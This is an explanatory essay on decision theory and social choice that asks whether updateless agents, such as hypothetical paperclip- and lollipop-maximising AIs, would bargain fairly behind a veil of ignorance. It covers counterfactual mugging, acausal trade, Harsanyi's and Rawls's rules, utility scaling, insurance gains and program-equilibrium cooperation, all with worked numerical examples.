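# Bargaining from behind a veil of ignorance among updateless agents

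## What is an updateless agent, and what would it bargain about behind a veil?

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment made famous by John Rawls. People choose the rules of their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy, so nobody can choose rules that favour their own wealth or talents. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes ideal contractualism as identifying the principles of justice with those that rational and mutually disinterested people would choose together from behind such a veil. Philosophers dispute what those people would choose. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) examines John Harsanyi's argument that Rawls's own set-up leads directly to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare.

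Updateless decision theory first appeared in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong about how an artificial agent should choose. An agent that follows the theory rates its options by the probabilities it held before it learned anything about its own situation. In a sense, it chooses before it knows whether it is strong or weak, and perhaps before it knows what it wants. Some writers have suggested that such agents would deal fairly with one another out of self-interest alone.

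### Choosing a policy

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent uses expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before some observation. An ordinary reasoner is *updateful*, meaning that it revises those probabilities after the observation and then picks the act with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities.

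An *updateless* agent keeps the prior for the purpose of rating its options, and the options it rates are policies. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy by its prior beliefs. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

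Σ P(s) · U(s, π),

where the sum runs over all the states s that the world might be in, P(s) is the prior probability of each, and U(s, π) is the utility the agent gets in state s if it follows π.

The standard illustration is a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices without error, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the money.

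| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent considers only the heads column, where paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it refuses. The updateless agent considers the last column and pays. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000, which makes the policy of paying worth $4,950 in advance.) Had the updateful agent known about the game beforehand, it would have wanted to commit itself to paying. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it fails to pay. But the agent did not know, so it has no such contract, and only the way it makes decisions could lead it to pay. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of reality, so that no other copy of the agent receives the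 $10,000.

Perfect prediction simplifies the puzzle, but the argument doesn't require it. It depends on how much more often Omega rewards agents who would pay than agents who would not. At stakes of $100 and $1,000, the paying policy does better on average if that gap exceeds ten percentage points. At Nesov's stakes, the gap only has to exceed one point.

An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Dai's post gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red and is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red balls among those left in the urn, and an updateful reasoner would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent act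 differently only where what the agent does in one situation affects how it fares in another.

An agent that rates single acts instead of whole policies can also end up with less money than it could have had. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The same person simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Dai's first version of the theory rated each act separately by the prior, so an agent following it can settle for $10 if it expects the simulated agent to do the same. His later version rates policies, so an agent following it takes $20 whichever way the coin lands. This change is essential for bargaining, because a promise such as "I will help when I am strong, and accept help when I am weak" covers two situations.

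### What there is to bargain over

Omega sets the terms, and the agent can only meet them or not. If a second agent takes Omega's place and is also choosing a policy, the two can bargain over how much the lucky party should give up and for how much in return.

Economists treat such questions as bargaining problems. A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could reach together, the utility each party gets from each outcome, and a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. If two people can share $10 by agreeing on a split, and otherwise get nothing, their disagreement point is zero each. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if neither person could get more without the other getting less. Taking $4 each and burning the rest fails this test, but both an even split and a split of nine and one pass it, so the test rules out waste without determining who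 gets what. The disagreement point does more to determine the split. If one person could get $6 without a deal, they would have no reason to accept $5.

Timing changes what people will agree to. In a card game, the *ex ante* stage comes before the cards are dealt, when nobody knows any hand. At the *interim* stage, each player has seen only their own cards, and *ex post*, all the cards are face up. Players might gladly agree ex ante to pool their winnings, but a player who holds four aces at the interim stage may no longer want to. Insurance works the same way, and it is the classic example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an essay on whether to strike deals before the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Some trades are possible only while both sides are uncertain who will need them. In the essay's scenario where nobody makes such deals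 early, one great power eventually pulls ahead, and the others then have nothing to offer it in a negotiation.

An updateless agent can know that it holds aces (the interim stage) and still follow the policy that looked best before the cards were dealt (ex ante). It may therefore still want a deal after learning something that would make an updateful agent lose interest.

The remaining ingredient is *acausal trade*, which is mutual benefit between agents who cannot interact, each acting on what it infers about the other's policy. Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) explains it through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each has a computer that runs a perfect simulation of the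 other's brain. One player thinks of a deal in which both cooperate, and uses the simulation to check whether the other, who is going through the same reasoning, would accept the deal and stick to it. If so, cooperating is safe, and the other player's check gives the same answer. Alexander then extends the idea to two superintelligences (artificial minds far more capable than any human) in separate universes, one devoted to protecting sentient beings and the other to making paperclips. The paperclip maker spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips.

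### The proposal at full strength

Alexander's essay also contains the boldest version of the idea that such agents would bargain fairly. He published the essay on April Fools' Day and calls it speculation, but the reasoning can still be taken seriously.

Alexander begins with two superintelligences that could go to war. If both know that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other 40, they can avoid fighting by merging into a single successor that pursues both sets of goals in a 60–40 mix. This is an ordinary bargain, with weights set by each side's strength. Alexander then brings in the counterfactual mugging. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before the decision the speaker had resolved to give charity if rich, on condition that the other would have done likewise. Someone who pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging has a similar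 reason to give here, even though the case in which the favour would be returned never happened. Alexander admits that he is ignoring complications, including whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts and whether anyone made the resolution before learning who was poor.

Superintelligences that trade acausally across many universes might reason the same way. The strong members of a pact might give the weak ones more weight than their strength would get them, because each member would want that treatment if it turned out to be weak. Alexander writes that if they negotiate this way, the pact will maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is close to what utilitarians take morality to be.

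The argument is stronger without God and the multiverse. Updateless agents judge their policies by a prior under which any of them might have been strong or weak. By that prior, a policy of giving when strong, provided the others would do the same, can be worth more to each agent than keeping everything. The agents can infer one another's policies well enough to enforce this condition. If the prior is early enough, each agent is uncertain even about its own values, so all of them rate policies by the same average over the positions they might have occupied. If each position is equally likely, they follow Harsanyi's rule, which is to choose the outcome with the highest average utility over all positions. (For a fixed number of parties, this outcome also has the highest total utility.) Even an agent that cares only about paperclips would adopt the fair policy, because it is the best policy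 by the agent's own prior.

### Two things an agent might not know

Much of the disagreement about the proposal is over the last step of that argument, which moves from one kind of ignorance to another.

Behind a *veil over facts*, an agent knows what it wants and is ignorant only of its circumstances, such as how strong it is. The counterfactual mugging is of this kind. The agent wants money on heads and wants money on tails, and a single utility function ranks the policies. Behind a *veil over values*, the agent does not know which values it will turn out to have. It must then give each possible set of values a weight, namely the probability of turning out to be the party that holds them. These are its *identity weights*. For parties i with utility functions Uᵢ and identity weights wᵢ, the agent maximises

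Σ wᵢ · (expected utility of party i under π).

The formula presupposes some way to put the parties' utilities on one scale, which a veil over facts does not demand.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, a post in a series on the subject, distinguishes the two with a variant of Omega's visit. Omega tells the agent that there was an even chance it would have been born as someone else, with radically different and stupid values. Armstrong thinks this gives the agent no reason to serve those other values. In the coin case, there could have been an earlier moment when the same agent, wanting the same things, would have gained by committing itself to pay. There was no such moment before the agent was born, and from its first instant the deal is a pure loss by its own values. As he puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late". One can accept this argument and still pay in the original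 mugging.

The two veils also leave different amounts to bargain about. Behind a veil over facts, a paperclip maximiser and a lollipop maximiser are each unsure of their strength, but one still values paperclips and the other lollipops. They may therefore prefer different deals, even though both gain from having one. Behind a complete veil over values, with the same prior and the same identity weights, the two would make the same calculation and reach the same decision, so strictly speaking they would not be bargaining.

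### Paperclips and lollipops

In a simple example, two such agents never meet. Agent A wants paperclips and agent B wants lollipops. A fair coin determines which of them controls 90 of the 100 units of resources and which controls 10. Either can spend units on what the other wants. Each agent's utility is the square root of the units spent on its own good, whoever spends them, so lollipops that A makes count in full for B even though B will never see them. If p units go into paperclips and 100 − p into lollipops, A's utility is √p and B's is √(100 − p). Returns diminish because the first unit spent on paperclips adds 1 to A's utility, while it takes three more units to add another 1.

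The disagreement point is the outcome without a deal, in which each agent spends everything it controls on its own good. This is the natural default for agents that join a trade only if they gain from it, like those Armstrong describes in a companion post, *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*.

The ex ante stage is the time before the toss. After the toss, each agent sees its own share and can subtract it from 100 to get the other's, so the interim and ex post stages coincide in this example. The veil covers only facts, since A has always wanted paperclips and B has always wanted lollipops. It would become a veil over values if the chooser did not know whether it would be A or B.

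A's simplest policy sets how many units it spends on lollipops when it controls 90 and how many when it controls 10. A can also make either number depend on what it infers about B, such as by giving only if B would have given as much in A's place. The coin makes one agent strong and the other weak, so when an agent gives from its 90 units, most of any return must come in the outcome that did not occur.

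## Which division does a veil of ignorance recommend?

Two agents who divide 100 units between paperclips and lollipops need a rule for choosing among the many Pareto-optimal divisions. The economist Harsanyi supported his rule with two easily confused theorems, only one of which relies on a veil of ignorance.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi first published the veil argument in 1953 and returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The argument begins with an account of moral judgement. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) gives the example of a wealthy man who favours capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. His view is only a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he compared the two systems without knowing his position under either.

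The argument then makes four assumptions about this chooser, whom the literature calls the impartial observer:

1. The observer has the same chance, 1 in n, of turning out to be each of the n members of society.
2. Turning out to be somebody means having that person's tastes as well as their income and position. To judge whether a menu full of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, the observer has to go by how much the students like fish.
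3. If the observer were certain of becoming a particular person, the observer would rank all options, including gambles, just as that person does.
4. The observer's own choices between gambles obey expected utility theory.

Each social arrangement is now a lottery with n equally likely prizes. If Uᵢ(s) is the utility of person i under arrangement s, the observer's expected utility is

(1/n) · U₁(s) + (1/n) · U₂(s) + … + (1/n) · Uₙ(s),

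which is the average utility in the society. The observer therefore prefers whichever arrangement has the highest average, and this is Harsanyi's rule.

The assumption about tastes came later than the rest. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds it in a footnote to the 1955 paper. He contrasts it with a similar argument that the economist William Vickrey made in 1945, in which the observer doesn't know what income they will have but judges every income by their own tastes. In the terms used here, Vickrey's veil covers facts, whereas Harsanyi's came to cover values. Mongin considers Harsanyi's version deeper, because an observer who keeps their own tastes isn't detached enough from their own position to make a moral judgement.

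Mongin is less convinced by the equal chances. Not knowing who one will be doesn't by itself make every possibility equally likely, so Harsanyi needs the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing favours one possibility over another. Philosophers have well-known objections to that principle. His second justification is that equal chances express the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight, but anyone who starts from that principle has assumed much of what the veil was meant to prove. That moral principle also doesn't help with a self-interested updateless agent, whose identity weights come from its prior and might be unequal.

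### The theorem without a veil

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. First, each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. Second, so does the overall ranking, which orders prospects by how good they are all things considered. The third premise, the ex ante Pareto principle, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. None of these premises involves ignorance about who anyone is.

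Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana can count as 1 and a coconut as 0 on each person's scale. An apple is worth a to Ann, and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. There are two ways of using a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
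| Toss 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Under either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good overall. Let W(a, s) be the overall value of an outcome worth a to Ann and s to Bob, with W(0, 0) set at zero. Then

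½ W(a, s) + ½ W(0, 0) = ½ W(a, 0) + ½ W(0, s),

and so W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s). When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking has to agree with hers, which makes W(a, 0) equal to a multiplied by some positive constant w. The same goes for Bob, with a constant v. The overall value is therefore w·a + v·s, a weighted sum of the two utilities.

One can dispute the step about the tosses, because Toss 1 always treats Ann and Bob alike, whereas Toss 2 always leaves one of them with a coconut while the other gets something better. Greaves acknowledges in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto principle.

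The theorem does not determine w and v, even if all its premises hold. Two agents could accept the theorem and still disagree completely about how to divide their resources, because one wants a high w and the other a high v. The veil is supposed to settle that disagreement by giving each position the same weight.

### Rawls and the worst-off position

Rawls also put his choosers behind a veil, but he expected them to choose by *maximin*, which means making the worst-off position as good as possible. In his view, they have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular position, and they would not risk a decent standard of living for a chance of something better. He added that they could more easily justify a cautious choice to others, including their descendants.

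Harsanyi replies that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires flying there the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, no matter how good the job is or how safe the flight. A person who applied the rule consistently could never cross a street either, since a car might kill them.

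Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers a choice between $100 if candidate X wins an election and $100 if X loses. It would be foolish to refuse both bets, since they cost nothing, and choosing either one means treating that result as at least 50 per cent likely. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. He uses the point about descendants against maximin too, since anyone who wasn't the worst-off person could complain that their ancestor had given that one position far too much weight.

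Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and offers reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. The plane example counts only against the rule for choosing. Harsanyi's medical example is a better test of the standard. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, though the drug would do the other patient far more good. Rawls answered that maximin applies to the large-scale structure of society, not to doctors and patients. Harsanyi found this answer weak, since a whole country faces the same choice when it allocates scarce medical staff.

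Updateless agents can choose by expected utility under the prior, so they don't have to settle what fairness is. Such an agent would follow maximin only if its prior made the worst position nearly certain, or if maximin happened to recommend the same policy.

Dégremont and Endriss (2011), in *Distributed Negotiation under Uncertainty as a Foundation for Theories of Social Welfare*, show that agents behind the same veil can reach different divisions depending on their decision rule. In their model, agents trade resources while expecting a lottery to reassign their identities afterwards, so that each will receive some agent's resources and tastes. Agents who maximise expected value trade until they reach the allocation with the highest average value, while those who consider only the worst case trade until the worst-off position is as good as it can be.

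### Four ways to divide 100 units

The rules recommend different divisions if we slightly change the paperclip and lollipop example. Suppose that a lollipop takes half as many resources to make, so that one unit of resources makes one paperclip or two lollipops. If x units go to A's paperclips and y = 100 − x go to B's lollipops, A's utility is √x and B's is √(2y).

Harsanyi's rule maximises the average, ½√x + ½√(2y). At the maximum, both agents have the same marginal utility, so 1/√x = √2/√y, which gives y = 2x. Maximin maximises the smaller of the two utilities. Since any gain for one agent is a loss for the other, this happens where the utilities are equal, at x = 2y.

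Another candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If both agents would get zero without a deal, the product is √x · √(2y), which is largest when x and y are equal. If the agents instead bargain from what they hold, with 90 units for A and 10 for B, the division stays the same because it is already Pareto-optimal.

| Rule | Units to A / B | A's utility | B's utility | Average |
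|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's rule | 33 / 67 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 8.66 |
| Maximin | 67 / 33 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.16 |
| Nash product from zero | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 8.54 |
| Bargaining from holdings of 90 and 10 | 90 / 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 6.98 |

Harsanyi's rule gives more resources to B because B gains more from each unit. Maximin gives more to A, to compensate A for having expensive tastes. Average utility differs by only about 6 per cent between the two rules, but A gets twice as many units under maximin, so A would have good reason to care which rule the veil supports.

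The recommended division also depends on what the veil covers. Behind Vickrey's veil, each agent keeps its own tastes and has an even chance of receiving either bundle of resources. A would then maximise ½√x + ½√y, and B would maximise the same expression multiplied by √2, so both would choose 50/50. In Dégremont and Endriss's version of this case, agents have no incentive to direct goods to those who would benefit most, since each expects to judge whatever it receives by its own tastes. The 33/67 division results only when A has to consider that it might want lollipops.

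### The need for a common scale

Doubling all of A's utilities, so that x units are worth 2√x, doesn't change what A wants or how it would choose. On the old scale, A was indifferent between 25 units for certain (worth 5) and an even chance of 100 units or none (worth 10 or 0). On the new scale, these amounts are worth 10, 20 and 0, and A is still indifferent.

But Harsanyi's rule now maximises ½(2√x) + ½√(2y), so it recommends 67/33 instead of 33/67. Maximin moves from 67/33 to 33/67, because A needs fewer units to reach any given utility. The Nash product doubles at every division, so its maximum stays at 50/50.

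The difficulty comes from how expected utility theory assigns numbers. It derives an agent's *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities* from that agent's choices between gambles. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, then an outcome in between has utility p when the agent finds it just as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This method determines how large one improvement is relative to another for the same agent, but it leaves the zero point and the unit arbitrary and gives no way to convert A's units into B's. Greaves accepts that without a common scale from somewhere else, Harsanyi's theorems support only a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which some people's welfare may count for more than others'.

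Harsanyi thought psychology could supply the scale. He argued that the same basic laws govern everyone's preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's utility function. Comparing two people then reduces to comparing how well off one person would be in two sets of circumstances. He admitted that such comparisons are often mistaken, but people make them constantly, for instance when deciding which friend would enjoy a present more.

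This is plausible for people, who resemble one another, but less so for a paperclip maker and a lollipop maker, which need not share any psychology. Mongin argues that even for people, an account that traces utility to shared causes can give every observer the same formula, but that formula need not give every individual the same weight.

A common alternative is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. In the example, Harsanyi's rule then maximises √(x/100) + √(y/100) and recommends 50/50, whatever scales A's and B's utilities started on. However, the result depends on which outcomes count as possible. If there were also a remote possibility of A getting 400 units, A's best outcome would have twice as much utility as before, so rescaling would halve A's other utilities and the rule would recommend 20/80. Rawls had criticised comparing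 people's welfare in this sort of way. Harsanyi agreed that such a procedure would need arbitrary moral assumptions, and said his own method did not use it.

The observer could also set the scale, since they must already have some view on whether it would be better to be A with 33 units or B with 67. But observers may disagree about this. Mongin finds that Harsanyi needs all observers to share preferences over whole lives, tastes included, and that he doesn't adequately defend this assumption. Without it, each observer gets their own utilitarian formula.

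This qualifies the claim that agents behind a complete veil over values have nothing left to bargain about. Even with a shared prior and shared identity weights, they can still disagree about how to scale the utilities. Suppose both agents think they are equally likely to turn out to be A or B, but one uses the original scale for A's utilities and the other uses the doubled one. The first will recommend 33/67 and the second 67/33, so they still have a division to bargain over. Doubling A's scale affects the rule in the same way as making an agent twice as likely to be A as B, so a dispute about scales can change the division as much as a dispute about probabilities.

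### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Even with a common scale, Harsanyi's argument would face an objection from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. His theorems add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians want to add up welfare, and he never showed that the two are the same. Rawls made the related complaint that these utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, which he said have no moral significance.

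Harsanyi argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express how much people care about things. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, his explanation is that the person attaches unusually great importance to getting $1,000 and unusually little to losing $5. But the buyer may simply like taking risks, and the purchase alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

In the example of A and B, the recommended division depends on how welfare is measured. If welfare is just the number of objects an agent gets, total welfare is x + 2y, which is greatest when B gets all 100 units. Harsanyi's rule instead adds the square roots of the numbers of objects, and gives A a third of the resources. Both measures rank outcomes the same way for each agent, but they differ in how much better one outcome is than another, which affects which division has the greatest sum.

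Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that there was no definite question for him to get wrong. Someone who asks for a cube "twice as big" might mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She thinks that talk of welfare, at least before decision theory, similarly left open how to measure the size of an improvement. Harsanyi chose one reasonable measure, and his theorems support the (weighted) utilitarian view stated in terms of that measure.

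In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start with a separate utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on the sum of individual utilities. They then prove that anyone who satisfies the conditions of the aggregation theorem must evaluate social states by a weighted version of that sum. Greaves objects that this assumes a definite notion of welfare independent of gambles, and she doubts that there is one.

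Self-interested agents can ignore this dispute when they choose a policy, because they maximise their own expected utility whatever "welfare" means. The dispute does affect how we should describe the result. Alexander suggests that a pact among superintelligences would come close to utilitarian morality, but that also requires the utilities in the pact to measure what utilitarians care about.

### Fair lotteries and stable agreements

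Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that Harsanyi leaves no room for fair procedures. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally. A hospital could give it to the first patient or toss a coin. An impartial observer with an even chance of being either patient has a 50 per cent chance of getting the kidney under both policies, and so is indifferent between them. Diamond thought a fair-minded person might well prefer the coin.

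Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this objection means giving up the *independence* axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Together with the theory's other axioms, it implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either outcome. A defender of Harsanyi can keep the axiom and count being passed over without a chance as a harm, which would lower the second patient's utility under the first policy.

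The objection also depends on timing, because the observer has an even chance of *being* the lucky patient only ex ante. The second patient already knows who they are, so the first policy gives them no chance. An updateless agent would still judge the two policies by its prior. If that prior gave it an even chance of being either patient, it would have no reason to want a second lottery unless it valued the procedure itself.

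Veil-of-ignorance arguments usually assume that everyone joins a single unanimous agreement, but such an agreement can also fail because some of the parties might do better by forming a smaller one. Suppose three agents can divide 100 units and any two of them can impose a division. An even split gives each about 33, so two of them can gain by taking 50 each. The third can then offer one of the two 60 and keep 40, and the agent left with nothing can make a counteroffer. Game theorists have modelled three-person bargaining behind a veil, adding just enough information to make binding coalitions possible, and found that a stable unanimous agreement may never emerge.

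Coalitions threaten a thin veil more than a complete one. To form a coalition, agents have to know something that sets them apart, such as wanting paperclips. If they all have equal chances of being anyone and use the same utility scale, they rank every division the same way, and no group has a reason to break off. That is why trade converges on the highest average utility in the model by Dégremont and Endriss when a lottery reassigns whole identities. Other kinds of reassignment can stop the trading immediately or keep it going forever. The agents in the model also accept any deal that looks good at the time, so the result doesn't show that agents who plan ahead would reach the same division.

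## How can agents with fixed values gain by agreeing before they know their strength?

An agent behind a veil over facts already knows what it wants, so a paperclip maximiser only has to compare the paperclips it can expect with and without a deal. It doesn't need the common scale that was a problem for Harsanyi's rule. A deal can benefit both agents by insuring them against being weak, or by using differences in the resources needed to make each good.

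### Insurance against being weak

In the original example, where the coin gives one agent 90 units and the other 10 and both goods cost the same, each agent's expected utility without a deal is

½√90 + ½√10 = 6.32.

Now suppose the strong agent always spends 40 of its 90 units on the other's good. Each good then gets 50 units however the coin lands, so each agent has a utility of √50, or 7.07. The deal creates no new resources, and A can expect an average of 50 units with or without it. A gains because falling from 90 units to 50 lowers its utility by 2.42, while rising from 10 to 50 raises it by 3.91.

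A and B would each find a guarantee of 40 units exactly as good as the gamble, since √40 is also 6.32. Any fixed division that gives each of them more than 40 units is therefore better for both than no deal, so they have 20 units left to bargain over.

This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that an agent with diminishing returns prefers a gamble's average payoff for certain to the gamble itself. Forethought points out that one party's bad luck need not be the other's good luck. Suppose A and B each toss their own coin for 90 or 10 units and pool whatever they get. Pooling doesn't help when both are weak, but it still raises expected utility from 6.32 to 6.70. The gain disappears only if their fortunes always rise and fall together.

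The gain also disappears if both agents have linear utility, meaning that every extra unit is worth the same to them. Each then values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 50 units. But a deal is worthwhile if even one agent has diminishing returns. If A's utility is linear and B's is still a square root, A can guarantee B 45 units and keep 55. B prefers this to a gamble it values at 40 units, and A gets five more units than it would expect from the gamble.

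Insurance doesn't have to lead to equal shares, because strength that an agent can foresee affects the terms even behind the veil. If A had a 75 per cent chance of being the strong agent, its gamble would be worth 62.5 guaranteed units and B's only 22.5. Both could still gain, but A would reject an even split, and they would have only 15 units to bargain over. The surplus shrinks more sharply in Forethought's example of two great powers, where the winner of a struggle controls 10,000 units, the loser controls 1, and utility is the logarithm of resources. At even odds, each side would accept anything above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. Once one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning, it demands at least 91 per cent of everything, and the surplus falls to 879.

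### Differences in cost

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has an example in which the agents don't know how hard their goods are to make. Lollipops are easy to make in world L and paperclips are hard, while in world P it is the other way round. A paperclip maximiser in world L meets a lollipop maximiser, which says that before it knew which world they were in, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip maximisers in P if they would give it all of theirs in L. It now wants the paperclip maximiser's resources. Ngo interprets updateless decision theory as requiring the paperclip maximiser to hand them over.

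For example, suppose the two worlds are equally likely under the prior and each agent has 50 units of resources in both. One unit makes 10 of the easy good or 1 of the hard good, and utility is the number of objects.

| | World L | World P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's paperclips, no deal | 50 | 500 | 275 |
| A's paperclips, with the deal | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| B's lollipops, no deal | 500 | 50 | 275 |
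| B's lollipops, with the deal | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

Unlike insurance, this deal increases the total number of objects, so it works even with linear utility. But it also makes each agent's prospects riskier, since A now gets either 1,000 paperclips or none, and diminishing returns make that risk less acceptable. If utility were the square root of the number of objects, the best deal that treats the two agents alike would put about 91 units into the easy good and 9 into the hard one. With logarithmic utility, a deal gains them nothing. Making a good easier to produce only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the agents can't do better than spending 50 units on each good in each world, which they already do without a deal.

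The gain is also limited. Even if a unit made a million of the easy good instead of 10, the deal would not quite double what each agent could expect, because in its favourable world A can add only B's 50 units to its own. Forethought finds the same limit for parties who value resources more in some outcomes than in others. Trading can at most roughly double what two equally rich parties achieve. In a large market, a party that cares mostly about an outcome with a 10 per cent chance can multiply its expected impact by at most 10, however much is at stake in that outcome.

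*Universes can specialize*, a post from April 2026, applies the argument to universes that all exist. Some universes may be much better suited than others to producing a given good. The post's main claim is that these differences are the most important source of gain from acausal trade, so each universe should mostly produce whatever it makes best relative to the others, regardless of who lives there. This benefits only agents who care about goods they will never see. The argument is easier to accept here than in Ngo's case in one respect, because somebody in another universe actually makes the paperclips. In Ngo's case, if world L is the only world, nobody ever makes the paperclips that A was promised in P.

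### A prisoner's dilemma between policies

Both agents can calculate these gains before the coin lands and still fail to get them. In the 90/10 example, suppose each agent chooses between two policies, *share* (spend 40 units on the other's good when strong) and *keep* (spend nothing on it). The table gives the expected utilities before the toss, with A's first.

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
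| A shares | 7.07, 7.07 | 5.12, 8.28 |
| A keeps | 8.28, 5.12 | 6.32, 6.32 |

If A shares and B keeps, A has 50 units when strong and 10 when weak, for an average utility of 5.12. B has 90 when strong and 50 when weak, for an average utility of 8.28. Each agent gains 1.21 by keeping, whatever the other does. Yet both prefer mutual sharing to mutual keeping, so the choice of policies is a prisoner's dilemma.

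This temptation arises before the toss, when neither agent knows its strength, unlike the regret that a strong agent might feel afterward. A is updateless and gives full weight to the outcome in which it is weak, but its own sharing helps it in that outcome only if B's policy depends on A's. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega created this dependence by rewarding only agents who would pay. With two separate agents, something else has to create it. As a comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* puts it, choosing policies updatelessly is the best way to exploit existing coordination, but it doesn't establish coordination between agents who had none.

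Ngo's worlds have the same structure. If A gives in L but B does not give in P, A expects 250 paperclips and B expects 525 lollipops. Each would expect 275 without a deal and 500 with one. However, the temptation to keep is much smaller relative to the benefit of the deal, because giving lowers an agent's own expected total by 25 objects and raises the other agent's by 250.

### Sharing only with those who share

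A could adopt the policy of sharing if and only if B would share in A's place, so B would lose by keeping. Game theorists have studied such policies by letting players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if its opponent is an exact copy. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another. But the program won't cooperate with an opponent whose code does the same thing and is written slightly differently.

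A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows why. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So "if P is provable, then P" is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any formal system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, since there is no proof that the program will cooperate.

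Cooperation is still not guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that transparency makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but that mutual defection remains one too. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its program alone. If both programs always defect, A gains nothing by replacing its own with FairBot.

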